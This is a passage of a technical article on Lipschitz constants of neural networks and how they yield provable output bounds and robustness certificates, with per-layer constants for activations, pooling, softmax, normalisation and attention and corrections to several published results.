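# Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks and Provable Bounds on Their Outputs

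## The question and the definitions it needs

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is a number that limits how fast the network's output can change when its input changes. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the output through a sequence of simple operations called layers, whose numerical weights come from training. After training, anyone can compute the output for a single input, but a safety question usually concerns a region containing infinitely many inputs. With a limit on the rate of change, we can use the outputs at finitely many points to bound the output across the whole region.

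Given a trained network f, a box of inputs and an objective w, the task is to find two numbers l and u and prove that l ≤ w(x) ≤ u for every input x in the box. The box restricts each input number to its own interval. For example, each pixel may differ by up to 0.1 from its value in some image. The objective w(x) is a single number computed from the network's outputs f(x).

Researchers who verify neural networks often pose this as a yes-or-no question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property relating its inputs to its outputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for giving up, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Bounds on w can answer such questions for any threshold t.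 If the property is w > t, a lower bound l > t proves it, and a single input with w ≤ t refutes it. If l ≤ t and no such input has been found, the question stays open.

A network with one input and three neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its building block is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Let

w(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2), for x in [0, 3].

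This function rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1 with slope 1, falls to w(2) = 0 with slope −1, and rises to w(3) = 1 with slope 1. Its true range is [0, 1].

### Output range, safety and robustness

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska showed that several verification problems differ only in the choice of w. The simplest choice is one of the network's outputs. In one of their experiments, a network had classified a small image of a handwritten 0 with 99.95% confidence. They let eight pixels take any brightness, held the rest fixed, and computed that the confidence in "0" ranged from 74.36% to 99.98%.

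Safety is the question of whether some other class can win. Write c₁, …, cₘ for the scores and j for the class that the network assigns to the original image. The objective is then the lead of the strongest rival,

w = max over i ≠ j of (cᵢ − cⱼ),

which is negative wherever class j wins. An upper bound u < 0 therefore proves that no rival overtakes anywhere in the box. The condition i ≠ j matters. In the theorem that Ruan and colleagues print, the maximum also runs over i = j, where the difference is 0, so the quantity equals 0 on every safe box however large the winning margin. An upper bound with any slack in it then comes out above 0, and the test fails on a network that is perfectly safe. For the handwritten 0 a shortcut is available: confidences add up to 100%, so if "0" never drops below 74.36%, all the rivals together never exceed 25.64%.

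Ruan and colleagues compare two networks by the width u − l for the same objective and the same box. The network with the narrower range is more robust, in the sense that the allowed changes move its output less. When eight pixels in an image of a 9 could vary, the confidence of one of their networks stayed between 94.2% and 100%, while another's ranged from 1.8% to 100%. Comparing the widths for two boxes on one network can also show which part of an image is more fragile.

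### What tests leave open

Test results alone do not limit a network's output between the tested points. Suppose we evaluate the three-neuron network at a thousand evenly spaced points of [0, 3] and never see a value below 0. Three more ReLU neurons can add an arbitrarily deep downward spike to w between two neighbouring test points without changing any of the thousand results.

Real networks have something like these spikes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes rarely have this effect. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise of standard deviation 1 made the images hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes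 of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A tester who samples at random could therefore go a long time without finding an adversarial example.

Searching with gradients is much better at finding them. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly steps in the direction that worsens the result fastest and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. But the gradient describes only a point's immediate surroundings, so the search can stop at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the box. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced this situation on purpose in *SoundnessBench* to test verification software. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 input numbers, to misclassify certain chosen points and classify the surroundings correctly. A gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods,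 both failed to find 206 of these points. In two of the networks, the researchers measured the distance from the chosen points to correctly classified inputs. It averaged 0.00026 in one, where the boxes extend 0.5 from the centre, and 0.00073 in the other, where they extend 0.2.

The training method was designed to hide these points, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary networks. It does show that a failed search, even a very long one, doesn't prove that there are none.

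A narrow spike must have a steep slope. To fall by 5 within a thousandth of a unit, a function needs a slope at least as steep as 5,000 somewhere, so a proof that the slope is never steeper than 1 rules out such a spike.

### Lipschitz continuity

A function f is Lipschitz continuous on a region X if there is a number K ≥ 0 such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X,

where the double bars measure the size of a vector. Any such K is a Lipschitz constant of f on X. If K is valid then so is every larger number, and the smallest valid one is the best constant. Some authors, among them Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, keep the name "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest. The wider usage is convenient in verification, where people mostly work with a K that they can prove valid and that may be well above the best.

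A constant is global if it holds for all inputs and regional if it holds only inside a stated region. Papers often call regional constants "local". The function x² has no global constant, because it gets steeper without limit, but on [0, 3] its best constant is 6. The three-neuron network's best constant is 1 globally and 0 on [−2, −1], where all three neurons output 0. Shrinking the region never raises the best constant and can lower it a lot.

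The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a condition of this type in an 1864 study of Fourier series, and about a decade later he used it to determine when a differential equation has a unique solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Szegedy and colleagues brought it to deep networks in 2013. They bounded how much each layer of an image classifier can amplify a change in its input, and suggested that the large bounds partly explain adversarial examples. In 2018 Ruan and colleagues connected it to global optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a function with many valleys, using an idea Piyavskii published in 1972.

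### Norms for vectors and matrices

A norm is a way to measure the size of a vector. Three are in common use:

- l1, the sum of the absolute entries
- l2, the ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- l∞, the largest absolute entry

The vector (3, −4) has l1 norm 7, l2 norm 5 and l∞ norm 4. The points within l∞ distance r of a centre form a box in which each input differs from its value at the centre by at most r.

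A Lipschitz constant depends on two norms, one for the input and one for the output. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write K with the subscript p→q for the constant when inputs are measured in lp and outputs in lq. For an objective w, the output is a single number measured by its absolute value, so only the input norm remains to be chosen.

Each choice of vector norms also induces a norm for matrices, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

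‖A‖ = max ‖Av‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

For a linear function x ↦ Ax + b, the outputs at x and y differ by A(x − y), so the function's smallest Lipschitz constant is the induced norm of A. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the formulas for two common cases. When inputs and outputs are both measured in l2, the induced norm is the largest singular value of A, also called the spectral norm. When both are measured in l∞, it is the largest row sum of absolute entries. For l1, it is the largest column sum of absolute entries. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm √2 in l2 and 2 in l∞ and l1.

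### The best constant as the largest slope

For a function that is not linear, the matrix to look at is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. It describes the function's slope at one point in every direction. On a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the best constant equals the largest induced norm of the Jacobian inside the region. (Strictly it is the supremum, since the largest value may be approached without being reached.)

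The total change f(x) − f(y) is the sum of the small changes along the segment from y to x. Each small change is at most the Jacobian's norm at that point times the length of the step, so if the norm never exceeds K, the total change is at most K‖x − y‖. No constant smaller than the largest norm is valid, because at a point where the norm is largest, a very short step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by nearly that norm times the step's length.

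The first half requires the region to be convex. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ 1. On a region made up of [−1, 0] and [1, 2], its slope is 0 throughout the interior, yet its outputs on the two pieces differ by 1. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state the result for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment between x and y, so that segment must stay inside the set. The task here uses a box, which is always convex, so the condition is met.

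ReLU networks have kinks, where the Jacobian does not exist. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable have zero volume. Jordan and Dimakis used this to prove the equality for functions with kinks, several outputs and arbitrary norms. If a segment runs along a kink, the bound holds on slightly shifted segments that do not, and by continuity it also holds on the original. At a kink they use a generalised Jacobian, which consists of the slopes found arbitrarily close by and all averages of them. At x = 1 the three-neuron network has slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so its generalised Jacobian there contains every number from −1 to 1. An average of slopes is never larger in size than the largest of them, so kinks never raise the maximum. The network's slopes on [0, 3] are 1, −1 and 1, so its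 best constant there is 1.

Software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, which has slope 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns 2 as the slope of this expression at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights in a ReLU network avoids this problem, though a network built by hand may not.

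For an objective w, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. With the l2 norm on the input, the best Lipschitz constant is the largest l2 norm of the gradient. With the l∞ norm, it is the largest l1 norm of the gradient, because each input coordinate can move the full distance in its worst direction and the contributions add up.

That difference is large in high dimensions. A vector with n entries has an l2 length of at most √n times its largest entry in absolute value, with equality when all the entries have the same absolute value. So a constant K for l2 gives a constant √n · K for l∞. The standard images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so √n = 28. If each pixel can move by up to 0.1, the corners of the resulting box lie at l2 distance 2.8 from its centre, and an l2 constant of 1 only bounds the objective's change from the centre by 2.8.

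If w is the sum of an image's 784 pixels divided by 28, its l2 constant is 1, and raising every pixel by 0.1 raises w by 2.8. If w is the brightness of one pixel, its l2 constant is also 1, but changing each pixel by at most 0.1 moves w by at most 0.1. A constant computed directly for l∞ distinguishes the two cases, since it is 28 for the first and 1 for the second. A constant valid for l∞ is also valid for l2, because the largest entry of a change never exceeds its l2 length.

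### What one evaluation proves

Suppose that K is valid on a box and that every point of the box lies within distance r of its centre c, in the same norm. Then, for every x in the box,

w(c) − K r ≤ w(x) ≤ w(c) + K r.

The centre of [0, 3] is 1.5, the distance to either end is 1.5, and w(1.5) = 0.5. With K = 1, this single evaluation proves that the whole range lies in [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], so the interval is correct but three times as wide as the true range. The constant K = 2 is also valid but looser, and widens the interval to [−2.5, 3.5]. If we used the invalid constant K = 0.2, we would get [0.2, 0.8], which is wrong because w takes the values 0 and 1.

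The same arithmetic gives a distance around an input within which a classifier's prediction cannot change. Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by M, and let K be an l2 Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. If the input moves by an l2 distance d, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 · K · d, because taking the difference multiplies the scores by a row whose nonzero entries are 1 and −1, and that row has length √2. The prediction therefore stays the same at any l2 distance below M/(√2 K). Brau and colleagues call this radius a certificate and point out that computing it takes one pass through the network once K is available.

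Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds of this type guarantee that no adversarial example exists, but large bounds do not show that one does. Similarly, the interval [−1, 2] does not show that w ever reaches −1.

### The enclosure that a certificate needs

A certificate is a bound on the true minimum or maximum that is proved to hold, given a valid K. For a chosen tolerance ε ≥ 0, a useful pair of certificates satisfies

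inf w − ε ≤ l ≤ inf w and sup w ≤ u ≤ sup w + ε,

where inf w and sup w are the lowest and highest values of w in the box. The inequalities l ≤ inf w and sup w ≤ u make the bounds true, and the other two keep them close. The interval [−1, 2] meets this definition for ε = 1 and for nothing smaller.

Without knowing inf w in advance, we can confirm that a proved lower bound l is within ε of it by comparing l with the smallest value of w found so far. Any computed value v = w(x) is at least inf w, so if v − l ≤ ε, then l ≥ v − ε ≥ inf w − ε.

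Published definitions do not always require the interval [l, u] to contain the network's true range. Definition 2 in the long version of the paper by Ruan and colleagues requires only that l ≥ inf w − ε and u ≤ sup w + ε, which limits how far the interval can extend beyond the range. With ε = 0.1, the interval [0.4, 0.6] satisfies this definition for the three-neuron network but misses most of the range. In the conference version, Ruan and colleagues require l and u to lie within ε of the true values on either side. That is a sensible measure of accuracy, but it still allows [0.1, 0.9], whose lower end is above the true minimum. Moving each end outwards by ε ensures that the interval contains the range, but the gap at each end can then be as large as 2ε.

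The repair affects how to read their results. They ran the digit experiments with ε = 0.05, so under the conference definition a reported minimum confidence of 74.36% guarantees only 69.36%. That is still more than half, so "0" remains the predicted digit.

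## Lipschitz constants of activations, pooling, softmax, normalisation and attention

To find a valid K for a whole network, we first need a valid constant for each layer. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's norm. The constants for the other layers need separate derivations. We use the same norm for a layer's input and output unless we say otherwise.

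Many layers split their input into separate groups of entries and apply a function to each group. If each function has constant L, so does the whole layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this for the l2 norm in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The squared change in each group's output is at most L² times the squared change in its input, and adding up the groups gives the same inequality for the layer. The argument also works in the other lp norms, but it fails if two groups share an entry.

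### Activation functions

An activation function acts on each entry separately, so the layer's Lipschitz constant in every lp norm is the function's largest absolute slope.

ReLU has slopes 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a factor α instead of replacing them with 0, so its constant is the larger of 1 and |α|. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is largest when σ(x) = 1/2, so its constant is 1/4. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which peaks at 1 when x = 0, so its constant is 1. The slope of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is the sigmoid, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the smallest valid constant is 1.

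Two popular activations, SiLU and GELU, have Lipschitz constants above 1. SiLU, also known as Swish, is xσ(x), and its slope is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Luo and colleagues show that this slope peaks where x tanh(x/2) = 2, near x = 2.40, at a value of 1/2 + x/4 ≈ 1.0998. GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. The derivative of this slope is φ(x)(2 − x²), so the slope peaks at x = √2, with a value of about 1.1289. Both functions have negative slopes for some negative inputs, but these only reach about −0.10 for SiLU and −0.13 for GELU, so the positive peaks are the Lipschitz constants.

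Software that assumes a constant of 1 for every activation will therefore produce false certificates for GELU networks. GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(2) is 1.954, so the output changes by 1.113 when the input changes by 1. GELU's constant begins 1.128904, so even 1.1289 is slightly too small. For a certificate we should round up, to 1.13 for GELU and 1.10 for SiLU.

Regional constants can be much smaller. If a sigmoid's input stays between 3 and 5, for example, its slope never exceeds 0.046.

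Some published regional constants are defined by comparing every point of the region with one fixed input, whereas the usual definition compares every pair of points. Avant and Morgansen (2021) use the fixed-input version in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. For a ReLU with fixed input −1 and other inputs up to 1, their constant is 1/2, because the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2. This constant gives a valid bound on the output when the function is evaluated at −1. It can give a false bound when the function is evaluated at 0, because the slope between 0 and 1 is 1. A search that evaluates many points therefore needs a constant valid for every pair.

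### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small window of entries with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest entry. For two versions x and y of the same window,

|max x − max y| ≤ max |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Max pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 in l∞, whether or not the windows overlap. To prove this, let x and y be two inputs to the same window, with max x ≥ max y, and let xⱼ be the largest entry of x. Since yⱼ is at most max y, the difference max x − max y is at most xⱼ − yⱼ. No output therefore changes by more than the largest input change.

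In l2, the Lipschitz constant of max pooling depends on whether the windows overlap. If they don't, each window is a separate group and the constant is 1. If the windows are 3×3 and each starts two pixels after the previous one (a stride of 2), neighbouring windows share a row or a column, and some pixels belong to four windows. When such a pixel is the largest in all four, raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1. The output vector then moves by √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the constant is at least 2.

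It is also at most 2. The squared change in each output is at most the sum of the squared changes in its window. Each pixel lies in at most four windows, so summing over all windows shows that the squared change of the output is at most four times that of the input. In general, if no entry belongs to more than n windows, √n is a valid l2 constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute n as the product of a vertical and a horizontal count. For windows of height h and stride s on an input of height H, the vertical count is min(h, H − h + 1)/s, rounded up, and the horizontal count has the same form.

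Avant and Morgansen note that people sometimes overlook the effect of overlapping pooling windows. For example, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives max pooling a constant of 1 and cites only the inequality for a single window. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) gives the constant as 1 when the window size equals the stride, a condition missing from the 2020 paper.

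Average pooling replaces each window with its mean. The sum of m numbers is at most √m times their l2 length, so the mean of a window with m entries changes by at most 1/√m times the l2 change of the window. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) states this 1/√m constant for one-dimensional signals. For non-overlapping 2×2 windows, m = 4 and the constant is 1/2. In l∞ the constant is 1, because raising every entry by the same amount raises the mean by that amount.

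For average pooling over overlapping k×k windows with stride s, *Achieving robustness in classification* gives the l2 bound ⌈k/s⌉/k, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With k = 3 and s = 2 this is 2/3. Average pooling is linear, so we can get a smaller constant by bounding the norm of its matrix directly. Along one direction, each row of the matrix has three entries of 1/3, so its squared length is 1/3 and its inner product with each neighbouring row is 1/9. The squared norm is therefore at most 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. The norm of the whole layer is the product of the norms along the two directions, so 5/9 is a valid l2 constant for it.

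### Softmax

A classifier usually ends with softmax, which turns n scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

To find the Jacobian, take the logarithm: log pᵢ = xᵢ − log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)). When xⱼ rises, the last term rises at rate pⱼ. So log pᵢ changes at rate 1 − pᵢ when its own score rises, and at rate −pⱼ when another score rises. Multiplying by pᵢ gives the rates for pᵢ itself:

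∂pᵢ/∂xᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for j ≠ i.

In matrix form, this is J = Diag(p) − ppᵀ, where Diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities and ppᵀ has entries pᵢpⱼ.

With two classes, let the probabilities be q and 1 − q. Then J is q(1 − q) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This matrix doubles the vector (1, −1) and sends (1, 1) to 0, so its l2 norm is 2. Its l1 and l∞ norms are also 2, because the absolute values of the entries in each row and each column add up to 2. In all three norms, J therefore has norm 2q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at q = 1/2.

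This is consistent with the sigmoid's constant of 1/4. With two classes, the first probability is σ(x₁ − x₂). Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by δ each changes the difference by 2δ, and so the probability by up to 2δ/4 = δ/2.

The same constant holds for any number of classes. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, adds up the absolute entries in row i of J:

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ × (the sum of the other probabilities) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

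This bounds the l∞ norm. The matrix is symmetric, so its l1 norm has the same bound. For the norms in between, Nair uses an interpolation inequality,

‖J‖ₚ ≤ ‖J‖₁^(1/p) · ‖J‖∞^(1 − 1/p),

and since both factors on the right come from numbers no larger than 1/2, softmax has constant 1/2 in every lp norm. If the network multiplies the scores by a number λ > 0 before applying softmax, the constant becomes λ/2.

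No smaller constant is valid. In l1 and l∞, the slope reaches 1/2 whenever one class has probability exactly 1/2. In l2 with three or more classes, it only approaches 1/2, as the probabilities of two classes both approach 1/2. Nair also measured the slope under small random changes to attention scores from trained language models. The largest values were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so slopes close to the worst case do occur in practice.

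Nair lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that assumed a constant of 1 in l2. Their bounds are valid but looser than necessary. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) shows how the value 1 can come from a crude estimate of the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It also mentions a 2022 proof of 1/2, so Nair's contribution is the result for all lp norms and the proof that it is tight. A different 2022 paper gave 1/4. The two-class example shows that this value is too small, so using it would make certificates false.

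When the objective w is the probability of a single class, its l2 constant is smaller still. The gradient of pᵢ is row i of J, and its l2 length is

pᵢ √((1 − pᵢ)² + the sum of the other pⱼ²).

The other probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so their squares add up to at most (1 − pᵢ)², with equality only if one of them equals 1 − pᵢ. The length is therefore at most √2 · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than √2/4 ≈ 0.354. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses √2/2, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

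When the scores are measured in the l∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a single probability is still 1/2, because the absolute values of its gradient entries add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. For the difference between two probabilities, the l2 constant is √2/2, which is √2 times the softmax constant.

### Corrections to the 2018 layer theorem

A theorem in the 2018 paper by Ruan and colleagues gives Lipschitz constants for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by W, adds a fixed vector and applies the sigmoid, the constant is ‖W‖/2. The proof bounds the sigmoid's slope, σ(1 − σ), by 1/2, but its largest value is 1/4, so the sharp factor is ‖W‖/4. The theorem's constant is valid but twice as large as necessary, so multiplying the constants of five sigmoid layers gives a result 32 times larger than the sharp factors would. For a tanh layer, the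 theorem gives ‖W‖, which uses the correct largest slope of 1.

The softmax part has a more serious mistake. The Jacobian in the proof contains xᵢ(1 − xⱼ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere, where x is the vector of input scores. The correct entries have the output probabilities in place of the scores. The theorem then gives the constant as the largest value of |xᵢ| + |xᵢxⱼ|, which can be far too small or far too large. If two scores stay between −0.01 and 0.01, the formula gives 0.0101. The true slope at equal scores is 1/2, about 50 times larger, so a certificate based on the formula could be false. If the scores can reach 20, the formula gives 420, which is valid but 840 times too large.

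Ruan and colleagues suggest evaluating their formula by bounding the scores through the earlier layers and the input box. The corrected Jacobian makes that step unnecessary, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. We can replace the softmax formula with 1/2 and keep the rest of the theorem. Its main conclusion, that all three kinds of layer are Lipschitz continuous, is correct. But they later describe trained networks as Lipschitz continuous whatever their activation functions. The theorem does not prove this, and it is false for some activation functions.

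### Normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation computes

γᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ

for each entry, where γᵢ and βᵢ are learned numbers and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over a batch of examples. After training they are fixed numbers, so the layer only multiplies each entry by a constant and adds another. Tsuzuku and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + ε), and this holds in every lp norm. An entry with σᵢ = 0.1 and γᵢ = 1 therefore contributes a factor of about 10. We can also merge the layer with a weight matrix before it and compute one norm for both, which is never larger than the product of the two.

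Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, takes the mean and variance over the entries of the current input instead. If all the entries are nearly equal, their variance is close to 0 and the layer magnifies tiny differences between them.

Without its learned parameters, layer normalisation outputs y/√(v + ε), where y is the input minus its mean and v is the variance of the d entries. Subtracting the mean never increases a vector's l2 length. A small change in y at right angles to y leaves v unchanged to first order, so the layer multiplies it by 1/√(v + ε). A change along y also alters v, and the layer multiplies it by the smaller factor ε/(v + ε)^(3/2). The l2 constant is therefore at most 1/√ε, and with three or more entries the slope reaches this value when all of them are equal. Multiplying the outputs by learned factors γᵢ gives an upper bound of max |γᵢ|/√ε.

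With PyTorch's default of ε = 0.00001, 1/√ε is about 316, and the constant grows without limit as ε approaches 0. A regional constant can be much smaller. If we can prove that the variance stays above 1 throughout a box, the factor that replaces 1/√ε is below 1. Brau and colleagues also describe a replacement that avoids this growth by centring the entries without dividing by their spread.

### Attention

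Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent their input as a sequence of N vectors, or tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. For tokens xᵢ and xⱼ, written as rows, standard dot-product attention computes the score

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K)/√d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors in the product. Softmax turns the scores in row i into weights Pᵢⱼ, and the layer's output for token i is the sum of Pᵢⱼ xⱼW_V over all j, where W_V is a third learned matrix.

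Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but a dot-product self-attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant because its scores are products of tokens. If the other tokens are large, a small change in one token changes its scores a lot, and the weights then apply to those same large tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the layer's slope is unbounded in every lp norm.

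A case with three tokens shows how this happens. Let each token be a single number, with values s, t and −t, and let all the matrices and d equal 1. The first output is

f(s) = (s·exp(s²) + t·exp(st) − t·exp(−st)) / (exp(s²) + exp(st) + exp(−st)).

At s = 0 all three scores are 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. Kim and colleagues identify the growing part of the slope, 2t²/3, as the variance of the three tokens. They also show that adding fixed vectors to xᵢW_Q and xⱼW_K doesn't solve the problem.

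In verification, however, the inputs lie in a box. Dot-product attention is continuously differentiable, so its slope has a maximum on that box. The layer therefore has a regional Lipschitz constant, whose value depends on how large the tokens can be.

Luo and colleagues collect three formulas for bounding the l2 Lipschitz constant of self-attention. Let δ be the largest Frobenius norm the token matrix can have, and let A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√d.

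- Hu and colleagues (2024): N(N + 1) δ² ‖W_V‖ (‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ + 1)
- Castin and colleagues (2024): √3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² δ⁴ (4N + 1) + N)
- Yudin and colleagues (2025): ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2δ² ‖A‖ M), where P is the matrix of weights and M is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P

For ten tokens with δ = 5, d = 1, and the norms of A and all three learned matrices equal to 1, the three formulas give about 5,500, 277 and 28. The last figure uses the worst-case values of ‖P‖ and M, which are √10 and 1/2. If we can prove that each token puts nearly all its weight on one other token throughout the region, M is close to 0 and the bound is smaller. All three formulas grow roughly with the square of δ.

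Layer normalisation before attention gives the combination a global Lipschitz constant, because it limits the size of the tokens. Before the learned rescaling, each normalised token has an l2 length of at most the square root of its number of entries. Attention has a finite constant on this bounded set, and layer normalisation has one everywhere, so their product bounds the constant of the combination. This bound can be very large because layer normalisation contributes a factor of 1/√ε.

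Other designs change the scores. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, −‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖²/√d. This L2 attention has a global constant if W_Q = W_K, together with a small change to the output matrix. A token then has distance 0 from itself, so it always keeps some weight on itself, and the weights of distant tokens fall off exponentially. Suppose the other N − 1 tokens all lie at the same scaled squared distance u. The weighted average of the squared distances is

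(N − 1)u·exp(−u) / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−u)).

Its largest value m satisfies m·exp(m + 1) = N − 1 and appears in the bounds that Kim and colleagues prove. It grows slowly with N, from about 2.6 for 100 tokens to 4.4 for 1,000. Their bound for the whole layer grows like log N in l∞ and like √N log N in l2. There is no global constant without the condition W_Q = W_K, but according to Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, that condition makes the model perform worse.

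Qi and colleagues instead divide the vectors in the dot product by their lengths, so the scores depend only on the angle between them. Near zero length, a tiny change can reverse a vector's direction, so they add a small constant ε to keep the slope finite. In 2025, Nair used the softmax result to remove a factor of 2 from Qi and colleagues' bound. The bound still contains terms that grow like N² and 1/√ε, so it may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, and they considered the Lipschitz designs better suited to stabilising training.

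### Layers with no constant

A hard threshold, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0, however small. Its outputs at −h and 0 differ by 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, so software that only samples gradients would report a constant of 0.

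Argmax, which returns the position of the largest score, also jumps when the two largest scores cross. This is why Brau and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition to a classifier's scores rather than its predicted label.

Continuity does not guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant. The function √|x| is continuous, but its slope grows without limit near 0, so it has no such constant on any interval containing 0.

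### Table of constants

All values are global. In the normalisation rows, γᵢ and σᵢ are the learned factor and the fixed standard deviation for entry i, and d is the number of entries in one token.

| Layer | l2 constant | l∞ constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with factor α | max(1, \|α\|) | max(1, \|α\|) |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SiLU, rounded up | 1.10 | 1.10 |
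| GELU, rounded up | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 | 1 |
| Max pooling, 3×3 windows, stride 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate 2×2 windows | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average pooling, 3×3 windows, stride 2 | at most 5/9 | 1 |
| Softmax, all probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Softmax, one probability | √2/4 | 1/2 |
| Batch normalisation after training | max \|γᵢ\|/√(σᵢ² + ε) | max \|γᵢ\|/√(σᵢ² + ε) |
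| Layer normalisation | at most max \|γᵢ\|/√ε | at most √d · max \|γᵢ\|/√ε |
| Dot-product attention | none; finite on a box | none; finite on a box |
| L2 attention with W_Q = W_K | finite; bound grows like √N log N | finite; bound grows like log N |
| Hard threshold, argmax | none, even on a box containing a jump | none, even on a box containing a jump |

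## Linear and convolutional layers, and the product bound for a whole network

The layers in the table have few or no learned weights. Most of a network's weights are in its affine and convolutional layers, whose constants depend on the trained weights, so we have to compute them for each network. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network.

### Affine layers

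An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned vector called the bias. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's smallest Lipschitz constant is the induced norm ‖W‖.

In l∞, this norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Output i changes most when every input entry moves by the same amount, each in the direction of the sign of its weight in row i, and the change is then that amount times the absolute sum of row i. In l1, the norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights. Moving input entry j alone changes the outputs by a total equal to the size of the move times the absolute sum of column j, and any other input change is a combination of such moves. Computing either norm takes one pass over the weights.

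The spectral norm has no formula this simple, but the row and column sums bound it. Setting p = 2 in the interpolation inequality from the softmax proof gives

‖W‖₂ ≤ √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞).

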